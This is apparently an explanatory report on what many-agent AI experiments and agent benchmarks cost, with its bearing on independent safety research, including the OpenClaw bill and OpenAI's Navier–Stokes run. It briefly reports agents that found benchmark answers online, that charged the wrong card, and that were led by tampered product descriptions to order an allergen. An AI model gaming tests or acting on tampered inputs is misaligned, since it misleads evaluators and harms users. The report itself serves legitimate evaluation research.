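# The cost of studying many-agent AI systems and its effect on independent safety research

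## How the cost of a many-agent experiment adds up

A many-agent experiment records how a group of AI agents behaves when its members can message or otherwise affect one another. Each agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, using tools to run code, open a web page or edit a file, then reading the result and choosing its next action. Researchers run these experiments to learn whether groups of agents cooperate, copy each other's mistakes, or start doing things nobody asked for. Groups range from a few agents to thousands. A many-agent run, meaning one execution with one group, can last for days, and an experiment can cost from a few thousand dollars to millions. AI companies have run the largest experiments, including a 10,000-agent run at OpenAI. Independent researchers, who study AI systems without working for the companies that make them, usually have to buy the computation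 from those companies. Their ability to check a claim about group behaviour therefore depends partly on the cost of a run, which anyone with a price list can estimate by hand.

### The price of one step

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. OpenAI calculates a customer's charge by multiplying the number of input, cached input and output tokens by the rate for each and adding the results. Input is everything the model reads before it responds, and output is everything it writes. The list price is the published rate per million tokens, which is what an outside customer pays, not what it costs the company to serve the model.

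A model keeps no memory between one call and the next. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, has to send the whole history again at every step. Providers soften this by caching: for some minutes they hold on to text that the model has already processed, and they charge less when it reads that text again. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) covers four flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its tests showed lower costs with caching for all four. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the cost of a single call as

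C = p_r·R + p_w·W + p_u·U + p_o·O

where R is the number of cached tokens the model reads again, W the new tokens that go into the cache, U the new input that stays out of it, O the output, and each p the matching price. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it offers for long agent tasks: $4 per million tokens of uncached input, $5 for cache writes, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. A cached token thus costs a twentieth of a fresh one and a hundredth of an output token.

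The cost of an experiment follows by addition:

Total = conditions × repetitions × (the sum of C over every agent and every step) + monitoring + analysis

A condition is one version of the set-up, such as a group with a shared message board or a group without one. A repetition is another run under the same conditions. Researchers need repetitions to distinguish an effect from chance. Monitoring and analysis both consist largely of reading transcripts, which record what each agent did at each step, including its written reasoning if the experimenters keep it.

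### Why long tasks are dear

Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each step and works for 500 steps. Real coding sessions grow at a similar rate. In two public collections that Park and colleagues analysed, the average session held 99,000 tokens over 84 steps in one and 140,000 over 87 in the other, or roughly 1,200 to 1,600 tokens a step. A 500-step task is much longer than these sessions.

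The agent reads 1,000 tokens at step 1, 2,000 at step 2, and 500,000 at step 500. Over all 500 steps it reads 1,000 × (500 × 501 / 2), or about 125 million tokens, although the final transcript is only 500,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps would mean about four times as much reading. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of how agents load the servers that run them, gives the same quadratic rule.

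The table gives the cost of this one agent's input on three current models. The second model's rates come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for its most capable model, and the third model's come from OpenAI's general price table.

| Model | Input / cache write / cached input / output, per million tokens | 500 steps without caching | 500 steps with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
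| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $5 / $0.20 / $20 | about $500 | about $27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $12.50 / $1 / $50 | about $2,130 | about $220 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.125 / $0.01 / $0.50 | about $21 | about $2.20 |

The two OpenAI rows include a surcharge that doubles the input rates once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, as it does here from step 273 on. Output would add only $2 on Opus 5.5 and about $6 on Astra if the model wrote a fifth of the text.

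Luna costs a hundredth of what Astra costs, which makes it appealing as a proxy model, a cheaper model that stands in for the frontier model being studied. Experiments would have to show whether a group of Lunas behaves like a group of Astras. Researchers can also use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware, and pay for machines instead of tokens.

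The cached column also depends on the agent never pausing for long. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and writing to a one-hour cache costs twice the base input price. If the agent at step 500 waits six minutes for a slow test or another agent's reply, its history drops out of the cache, and sending the half-million tokens again costs $2.50 instead of $0.10 for a cached read. This could happen often in a group where agents wait for each other.

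Even at the discount, re-reading becomes the largest cost of a long run. Park and colleagues found that its share of the bill rose from 13–30% in the shortest sessions to 53–73% in the longest. In *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents worked on programming and optimisation problems for up to a billion tokens per run. In the four runs for which the paper breaks down token use, cached input made up 90–95% of all tokens.

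Summarising old context is the usual remedy, because it limits how long the history gets. Suppose that whenever the agent's history reaches 100,000 tokens, the model replaces it with a summary of 10,000. The same 500 steps then require reading about 27 million tokens, roughly a fifth as many as without summaries, and cost about $9 on Opus 5.5 with caching. The cost falls by a smaller proportion than the token count because researchers still pay the full rate for every new token, pay the output rate for the summaries, and have to start a new cache after each one.

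*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 ways of shortening an agent's history in nearly 35,000 runs of three open-weight models. For one of these models, working on real software faults from SWE-bench, shortening the history reduced token use to between 40% and 70% of the original. Deleting old tool results reduced tokens to 57% and the bill to 71%, with almost as high a success rate. Summarising the history saved about as many tokens, but the agent solved 11 percentage points fewer tasks. In research on groups of agents, a summary can also alter the experiment by leaving out what another agent wrote.

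Running shorter tasks would also cut costs, but short runs can't reveal behaviour that takes days to appear, however many are run. On each of four large software problems, the framework Zhang and colleagues proposed trailed the best rival after 175 million tokens but led after 700 million. Each method was run only once, so the reversal is only suggestive.

### Why large groups are dear

If agents work side by side and never communicate, a hundred of them cost a hundred times as much as one. Messages change this. Let each of N agents add *a* tokens of its own work per step and send *b* tokens of messages, and let every agent read every message. Each history then grows by a + (N − 1)·b tokens a step, and over T steps the whole group reads about

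N × (T² / 2) × (a + (N − 1)·b)

tokens. While the group is small the agents' own work dominates and the cost rises in proportion to N. Once the incoming messages outweigh the work, it rises with the square of N.

Suppose *a* is 1,000 and *b* is 20, as when each agent sends a 100-token message every fifth step. Messages then add more tokens than the work does once the group has a little over 50 agents. With caching, the input for 200 steps on Opus 5.5 costs about $60 for 10 agents and about $1,500 for 100, or 25 times as much for ten times the agents. A group of 1,000 could not run for 200 steps this way, because each agent would take in nearly 21,000 tokens a step and fill the model's context window (the most text it can hold at once, here a million tokens) before step 50.

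Large groups therefore need to limit who reads what, through small teams, a board that agents search when they need something, or a coordinator that passes on selected results. If each agent reads only *k* others, cost grows with N × k instead of N². The coordinator can itself become expensive. In one of the frameworks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the coordinator kept a single long session and read about 99,000 tokens in an average call, compared with 8,000 at the start of a fresh session. It used 8 to 11% of all tokens. Their own coordinator started a fresh session each time from a short digest of results and used about 0.5% of all tokens or less.

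These are sensible ways to cut costs when the goal is to get work done. An experimenter has less freedom to use them, because who reads whose messages is often what is being studied. For example, an experiment can't show how a bad idea spreads through messages if the agents can't see what the others write.

### One group is one observation

Agents in the same run can influence one another, so a run with 1,000 agents can be a much smaller sample than it looks. Suppose the agents share a message board and 600 of them break a rule. A pollster with 1,000 respondents would report a rate of 60% with a margin of error of three points, but that margin is valid only if the agents acted independently. One of them may have posted a shortcut in the first hour that the others read. In a second run, that post might come late or never, and only 12 agents might break the rule.

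Counting such linked cases as separate ones is an error ecologists call pseudoreplication. The title of *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in language models: even identical copies stop being independent replicates when they interact. A formula from survey statistics measures the loss. If the average correlation between members is ρ, then N members carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 agents carry as much information as about ten independent ones. Researchers can't estimate ρ from a single run, because they have to compare several groups.

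In a study of group behaviour, each group is one observation, so a run of 1,000 agents is one data point. The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One run is enough to establish that a group of agents can do something, but it gives almost no information about how often groups do it. If a behaviour appears in every one of n runs, the lower 95% confidence bound on its true rate is 0.05 to the power 1/n, which is 5% after one run, 55% after five and 90% after thirty. A claim that one condition causes more of the behaviour than another needs several runs of each.

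Only some researchers can afford repeated runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates a technology forum, uses 30 independent runs with identical settings and describes earlier work's reliance on single runs as a critical limitation. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, repeats its cheap cases but gives only single-run results for three economic forecasts, because replication at that scale "exceeds a typical research budget". Zhang and colleagues put the cost of one long run at "hundreds to thousands of dollars" and ran most configurations once. On the one task where they ran every method three times, their own framework averaged 1,112 processor cycles (fewer is better) with a standard deviation of 9, while the strongest rival averaged 1,276 with a standard deviation of 134. With that much variation, a single run of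 each could have shown a gap far smaller or far larger than the average.

Repetitions are also hard to budget for. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each. The most expensive of the four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases two runs of the same task differed 30-fold in token use. The models' forecasts of their own token use were consistently too low.

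### Reading what the agents did

A thousand agents of the kind priced above, each taking 500 steps, would produce 500 million tokens of transcript. Having Opus 5.5 read all of it once costs $2,000 at list price. Anthropic's batch service halves that price for work that can wait, such as transcript analysis. It is poorly suited to running agents, because an agent needs the answer to one step before it can begin the next. One reading costs far less than the input for the run itself, which is about $27,000, but researchers seldom have only one question about their transcripts and may need several readings. Live monitoring can cost much more. If a monitor uses the same model and re-reads an agent's full history at every step, it doubles the input cost.

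For *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) collected 1,600 runs of web-searching agents, which took 1,037 hours of cumulative running time. Evaluating the runs took another 318 hours, nearly a third as long. In the second stage of the evaluation, two automatic judges examined each round of a run, and a third was used where they disagreed. People then checked samples of the verdicts, and token prices don't cover the cost of that work.

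Tools and hosting add smaller sums. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches and $0.08 an hour for each agent session on its managed service. Running 1,000 agents continuously for four days would therefore cost about $7,700 in session fees.

### The OpenClaw bill

Published cost figures for large groups of agents running over long periods are rare. One comes from Peter Steinberger, the developer of the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, who joined OpenAI in February 2026 and posted a screenshot of his usage that May. According to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, about 100 instances of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests over 30 days, at a price of $1,305,088.81, which OpenAI paid. Three people oversaw the agents, which reviewed proposed changes to the OpenClaw code, looked for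 security holes, merged duplicate reports and wrote fixes. The average request used about 79,000 tokens, as one would expect from agents that carry long histories from step to step.

The $1.3 million bill reflects a faster, more expensive service mode. Steinberger estimated that the same work would have cost about $300,000 without it. The Next Web, in *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, divides the two totals by 100 agents and gets roughly $13,000 and $3,000 per agent per month. The lower figure is about $100 per agent per day.

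That lower figure is probably too low. OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed GPT-5.5, the main model on the dashboard, at $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those rates, 603 billion tokens would cost $301,500 if all of them were cached input. With the mixtures of cached, fresh and output tokens that Zhang and colleagues recorded, they would cost about $590,000 to $760,000. OpenAI's fast mode now costs exactly double the standard rate, and half the actual bill is about $650,000, which falls inside that range. The agents may have used cheaper models for part of the work, which would lower the total, but $100 per agent-day is still best read as a minimum, and $200 is at least as plausible.

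Even at the minimum rate of about $100 per agent-day, running 1,000 agents for four days costs about $400,000. Five repetitions cost $2 million. A second condition, needed for comparison and also run five times, brings the total to $4 million before any monitoring or analysis.

This estimate extrapolates from coding work. Steinberger's agents mostly handled separate jobs on one project. Agents that read each other's messages all day would cost more each, while agents that spend hours waiting for an experiment or a web page would cost less. List prices have also changed since May. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of a few, which is enough to distinguish a $400,000 experiment from a $4,000 one.

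The same usage can cost less than the list price. Tom's Hardware equates the $300,000 of usage with about 60 Codex Pro subscriptions, which would cost $12,000 at $200 a month each. But companies set flat rates with human typing speeds in mind and can withdraw them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic blocked its Pro and Max subscribers from using OpenClaw and similar frameworks. A researcher might instead receive API credits, which are prepaid or donated use of a company's models through its programming interface. Another option is to work as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems.

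Even a researcher with enough money may have to run the experiment slowly, because companies also limit how many tokens or requests a customer may use per minute or day. At the pace of the OpenClaw agents, 1,000 agents would use about 140 million tokens a minute. The highest tier that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra allows 40 million, so if cached tokens count in full towards the limit, the agents would have to run at less than a third of that pace. Anthropic refers customers who need more than its top standard tier to its sales team.

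## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the price of repeated tests

Testing agents one at a time is cheaper than testing them together, because no agent has to read another's messages. The best public account of what it costs outside researchers is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by Princeton University. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks included fixing faults in real software, reproducing the results of published papers, finding things on live websites and changing airline bookings. The team paid about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, each consisting of one agent working on one task once, or a little under $2 per attempt.

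### What the $40,000 bought

The team started the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) because published agent scores were hard to compare. Research groups had tested different models with different scaffolds, and only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of HAL's models with the same scaffold. The team wrote software that runs any agent on any of the benchmarks, spreads the tasks over hundreds of rented virtual machines and logs every model call with its price. Tests that would take weeks if run one task at a time finished in hours.

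These jobs were short compared with those in the previous section. The logs hold 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per attempt, whereas the 500-step agent priced above reads 125 million. The cost of running one model with one scaffold through all of a benchmark's tasks ranged from 12 cents, for Gemini 2.0 Flash writing scientific code without tools, to $1,790, for Claude Opus 4.1 repairing 50 software faults. Part of the spread came from list prices, since Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Flash. The rest came from the tasks and from how many tokens each pairing of model and scaffold used.

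Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. Each row of the table compares a cheaper configuration with a more expensive one from the same benchmark, using results that Kapoor and colleagues published. In the last row, the extra spending did improve accuracy.

| Benchmark | Cheaper configuration | More expensive configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AssistantBench (web research) | o3: 38.8% for $15 | Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning: 13.8% for $780 |
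| Online Mind2Web (live websites) | GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold: 42.3% for $171 | Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold: 40.0% for $1,577 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software faults) | o4-mini, low reasoning: 54% for $259 | Claude Opus 4.1: 54% for $1,790 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning: 37.8% for $66 | Claude Opus 4.1: 51.1% for $412 |

The costs in the software row are too high because the team's accounting ignored cache discounts for that scaffold, but the general pattern doesn't depend on that row. The most expensive model reached the frontier of best accuracy for a given budget on only one of the nine benchmarks, and setting a model to reason for longer gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. However, configurations that used more tokens tended to score higher on six of the nine benchmarks, so the extra tokens aren't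 generally wasted.

An outsider who wants to know how well agents can do a job may therefore save a lot of money by choosing the model carefully, but someone studying how a particular frontier model behaves cannot switch to a cheaper model.

### What the budget left out

Cost also shaped the design. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as they spent on everything else. They used 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They say cost forced them to run most configurations only once.

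Spending limits also restricted testing. Anthropic's default was $5,000 a month, even for customers on its highest tier, so the skipped test would have taken four months without special approval. Rate limits caused errors as well, because if an agent hit one and its scaffold failed to retry, the benchmark counted a wrong answer even though the model had never replied.

The team spent $1,000 testing one scaffold for the airline benchmark but had to throw away the results, because an automated reading of the transcripts showed that the scaffold's file of worked examples contained questions from the test.

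### Why one attempt per task is weak evidence

An agent's choices are partly random, so a second attempt at the same task may end differently. On a 50-task benchmark, the score of an agent that averages 54% can vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 7 points. Two agents that are 10 points apart could easily swap places in a rerun. On the 300 tasks of Online Mind2Web, the standard deviation can be nearly 3 points, which is more than the gap between the two configurations in the table.

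A single score also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents both score 60%. One solves the same 60% of the tasks every time, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task. If both attempt every task eight times, the first will succeed every time on 60% of the tasks, and the second on fewer than 2% (0.6 to the power 8). Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of testing costs on a site where researchers share models and data, cites a real example from the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench. An agent's success rate fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts.

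*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task. If p is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the task, its consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The agent's score on a benchmark is the average over all tasks. With only one attempt per task, p must be 0 or 1, so every agent scores as perfectly consistent. The paper, which shares several authors with HAL, applies this measure and eleven others to 15 models and finds that two years of model releases raised accuracy much more than reliability.

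Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts at every task would cost roughly $320,000, which is HAL's bill multiplied by eight. Eight attempts reduce the chance variation in an average score by a factor of 2.8, but an agent that succeeds in all eight attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as low as 69%, by the confidence bound given in the previous section.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has paused adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability, according to its website. Hugging Face attributes the pause to the noise in published scores and the expense of reducing it. The pause had begun by April 2026, so outsiders won't find a common test of later models such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra there.

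Repeating a test several times in one week also can't catch changes made later. The website now lists a score of 53.1% for o4-mini, on low reasoning, on 307 programming-contest problems, while the original paper reported 30.9% with the same scaffold. Chance alone can hardly produce a jump of 22 points on that many tasks, so something in the set-up had probably changed. Kapoor and colleagues describe a case in which the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so tests from before and after the switch were tests of different models.

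### Why agent tests resist shortening

Older benchmarks score one answer to each question. They could also be expensive. HELM, a Stanford test of 30 models in 42 scenarios, cost about $100,000 in fees and computing. But Hugging Face recounts that researchers later cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Others used 100 of the 14,000 questions in the MMLU exam to estimate models' scores with an error of about 2%. The differences between models were concentrated in a small share of the questions, and most of the others only confirmed the ranking.

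*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) looked for a similar saving with agents by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or none does, can't help to rank agents. In the statistical model behind the rule, a task's information about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it, so it is greatest when p is one half. The filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter (Hugging Face gives 2 to 3.5 times). Rankings worsened most in the check that used tasks chosen from results on other scaffolds, but even there the best selection method put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

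The saving is smaller partly because the task lists are already short. HAL's benchmarks in this study had between 45 and 307 tasks, and one, SciCode, had only four in the middle band. The tasks also had little redundancy, as the average correlation between agents' results on pairs of tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. Each task left after filtering still requires a long attempt, and its result can vary randomly from one attempt to the next.

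The filter has a more serious drawback for safety research, because it preserves the order of agents much better than their scores. A safety researcher usually wants a rate, such as how often an agent charges the wrong card. In the easiest check, the selected tasks explained 90% of the variation in full scores, but this fell to 54% when agents were randomly divided into groups. The same rule applied to misbehaviour would drop every task on which misbehaviour is rare. Someone also has to pay for full tests of many agents before anyone knows which tasks lie in the middle.

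If the dropped tasks cost as much as the others, the filter would cut the cost of running HAL eight times from $320,000 to between $96,000 and $179,000, which is still more than twice the cost of the original run.

### Sharing the logs

The other remedy in the Hugging Face survey is to stop paying for the same test twice. An AI company, a university, an auditor and a journalist may run overlapping tests, and each may publish only a single accuracy figure that nobody else can build on. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, has devised Every Eval Ever, a common format for complete results, with converters for popular testing software.

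According to the survey, using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression technique combined. It offers no calculation for this, and on any one benchmark, Ndzomga's filter already achieves about the same saving as using each result twice, which halves the bill. A better argument for reusing logs is that researchers can use them to answer questions nobody had in mind when paying for the runs. HAL's team publishes its transcripts in full, encrypted so that the answers don't leak onto the web. Ndzomga, who is also one of HAL's authors, worked from results already on HAL and a second leaderboard. The HAL team's automated reading of 2,184 transcripts found agents that had found a benchmark's answers online and agents that had booked flights on the wrong credit card, neither of which would show in an accuracy score.

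A log may show the step at which an agent went wrong, but it can't show whether the agent would have succeeded without the error. To learn that, researchers have to restart the agent from that step with the error corrected. Kapoor and colleagues considered doing this and found it beyond their computing budget.

### Prices in mid-2026

Tokens have become cheaper since HAL's first tests. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1, nearly four times its current rates for Opus 5.5. The cost of testing hasn't fallen as much, because researchers now set much longer tasks.

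*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 756 attempts in June and July. The average cost per task was $3.90 for LongCat-2.0, $16.50 for GPT-5.5 and $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. At those averages, 108 attempts cost about $420 with LongCat and $9,700 with Opus. These figures are calculated at the full price for all input, so caching would lower them, probably by a lot on tasks this long. The whole study, which also compared scaffolds and gave some agents lessons from earlier runs, took about $100,000 worth of model use.

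Here, repeating the tests changed the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted each model's best attempt of three, and 0.237 when they averaged all three. Opus led GPT-5.5 by only 0.018 on best attempts but by 0.076 on average. Paying more seems to have improved consistency more than peak performance, and a study with one attempt per task could not have distinguished the two.

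In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, some people who test models before release complained that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that security benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build and run. Testers often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage cap. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder security benchmark based on unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

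Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that the short deadlines, limited access and expensive benchmarks all follow from companies granting access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." He may be overstating this for the benchmarks, since the price of a software flaw doesn't depend on any AI company's goodwill, but he is surely right about the deadlines and limited access. A larger grant would let HAL's team repeat its tests on released models, but it wouldn't give more time to a tester who has three days and a shared connection.

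### A safety test for a few thousand dollars

Some safety questions are still cheap to study. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) tested seven agents on 750 simulated errands in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Each errand contained something planted to make the agent break a safety rule. In one example, the agent knows about a customer's allergy but orders the allergen anyway because someone has tampered with the product description. The attacks succeeded in 25 to 60% of errands, depending on the agent.

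Running seven agents on each of 750 tasks takes 5,250 attempts. These would cost about $2,300 at 44 cents each, the median that Ndzomga reports for HAL's airline benchmark, which simulates similar work. The true figure could be lower, because the list of models leans towards cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The estimate also leaves out considerable labour. Two people checked every verdict of the automatic judge and corrected fewer than 5%.

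The test is cheap because the tasks are short and the agents fail often. When an agent fails 40% of the time, 750 tasks are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 4 percentage points. But for a behaviour that appears once in a thousand attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $90 each, the average for Opus 4.7 on the long research tasks, those attempts would cost $270,000. The test also used cheap models, so its results are only indirect evidence about frontier models.

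### When the thing tested is a group

Repeating tests is the cost that grows most when researchers move from single agents to groups. Running HAL's test on 50 software faults eight times gives 400 separate outcomes, but running a group eight times gives only eight, because each run of the group counts as one observation.

Shortening the test also helps less with many agents, because a run often has a single shared task, which leaves nothing for a difficulty filter to remove. Researchers have more combinations to compare, since they can vary who reads whose messages as well as the model and the scaffold. Rate limits also do more damage. In HAL, an agent that hit a cap and failed silently spoiled one answer, but in a group it may also change what other agents do by leaving them waiting for a reply.

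The simulated environment, scoring rules and logging software cost about the same to build for one agent as for a thousand. Running the agents costs at least $100 per agent-day, as estimated from the OpenClaw bill. At that rate, the $40,000 that paid for HAL's 21,730 attempts would cover at most one four-day run of 100 agents together. Shared logs become more valuable as the number of agents grows, because fewer people can afford to produce their own.

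## OpenAI's 10,000-agent mathematics run and who could repeat it

In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents together for nearly four days, and they solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the run and gives enough numbers for a rough estimate of its cost. OpenAI doesn't know whether it needed so many agents.

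### What OpenAI did

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. For about 90 years, nobody could show whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's agents found a singularity in which a vortex spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

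The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They set a new model, still in training, to work on all the open Millennium problems and several others, some of them easier. They describe the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Each agent could run code and read a stored copy of the web. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For example, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite.

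One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex to combine the most useful ideas from the separate groups and gave the results to the agents. While the agents were working, it also switched to a version of the model that had been trained further.

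The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents wrote about 300 billion output tokens and sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems, including about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 13 million tokens, or 41 per second, and sent about three messages an hour. The actual figures for a typical agent probably differ, because OpenAI was moving agents between problems during that time.

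The agents can't all have read every message. Even at an average of only 100 tokens each, the 2.7 million messages would total 270 million tokens, more than 250 times Astra's context window. OpenAI doesn't report which agents read which messages, although a researcher studying group behaviour would ask that first.

### What outsiders could check

Outside mathematicians could examine the proof because OpenAI published a written version and the Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found in October that the two don't match, but according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code is a valid solution.

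None of this required access to the agents. Mathematicians can check a proof without repeating the search that produced it. But checking a claim about how the agents worked together requires their messages and transcripts.

Reading those records would cost far less than producing them. At Opus 5.5's list price for input, reading 130 billion tokens of output once would cost about $520,000, or half that with the batch discount. Reading only the 2.7 million messages would cost about $5,400 at list price if they averaged 500 tokens each. A university could afford that, but only OpenAI can grant access to the messages.

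Outsiders also can't check how independently the agents reached their result. The effort began with a rumour about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. The two had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and Codex extensively. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was public. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. It offered to show the pair all of its prompts, which would let them see what OpenAI told the agents during the run, but not what the model had learned in training.

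### What the run cost

OpenAI did not publish a cost or the number of input tokens. Its executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This could be the list price of the tokens or what the computation cost the company.

The model was unreleased and had no list price, so outside estimates have to use another model's price. At OpenAI's rate of $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, 130 billion tokens would cost $2.6 million, and at its $50 rate for Astra, they would cost $6.5 million. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post that shares OpenAI's title, applied the Astra rate to all 300 billion tokens and got $15 million. Astra is the better stand-in because the new model was more capable,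 and the new model's eventual price could be higher still.

These figures leave out everything the agents read. Agents re-read their history on every call, so the total depends on how much they write each time. The table uses Astra's list prices and an assumed average history of 100,000 tokens, all cached.

| Output per call | Calls per agent in 88 hours | Cached tokens read, whole group | Cost of reading | Reading plus output |
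| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 tokens | 1,300 (one every 4 minutes) | 1.3 trillion | $1.3 million | $7.8 million |
| 1,000 tokens | 13,000 (one every 24 seconds) | 13 trillion | $13 million | $19.5 million |
| 400 tokens | 32,500 (one every 10 seconds) | 32.5 trillion | $32.5 million | $39 million |

Storing each output token in the cache once would add $1.6 million to every row. Tool results and messages from other agents would add more, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

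A higher, widely repeated figure of more than $40 million comes from the headline of a Latent Space newsletter, *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* (2026), which gives it beside the 130 billion tokens. The newsletter shows no calculation and later lists the compute budget among the details missing from the posts it summarises. Forty million dollars for 130 billion output tokens is about $308 per million, six times Astra's output rate.

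Several assumptions could produce that figure. The agents might have made very short calls, as in the last row of the table, but agents working on a proof are likely to reason at length between tool calls, which makes the first two rows more plausible. The new model might cost several times as much as Astra. Or the estimate might cover all the problems OpenAI attempted, since 300 billion output tokens at 1,000 tokens per call would cost $45 million.

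As a separate check, running 10,000 agents for 88 hours at the OpenClaw bill's rate of $100 to $200 per agent-day would cost $3.7 million to $7.3 million. That bill was mainly for GPT-5.5, and Astra's rates are 1.7 to 2 times as high, so the same usage would cost about $6 million to $15 million at Astra prices.

The list-price cost was therefore most likely between $6 million and $20 million, which also fits the executives' "millions" better than $40 million does. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by publishing its input-token count and the price it would charge for the model. Until then, $2.6 million is a reasonable minimum for what an outsider would have paid, and $40 million remains possible. Even the minimum is more than the $1 million prize, which OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim.

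### Whether it needed 10,000 agents

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, discussed the run on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that he had no evidence that the problem required 10,000 agents. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't made the comparison because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

Brown gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." Understanding AI suggests he may have meant that a single agent would probably have found the proof eventually, and that the large group found it sooner. That may be right, but without a comparison with a single agent, his 10% figure is an expert's guess.

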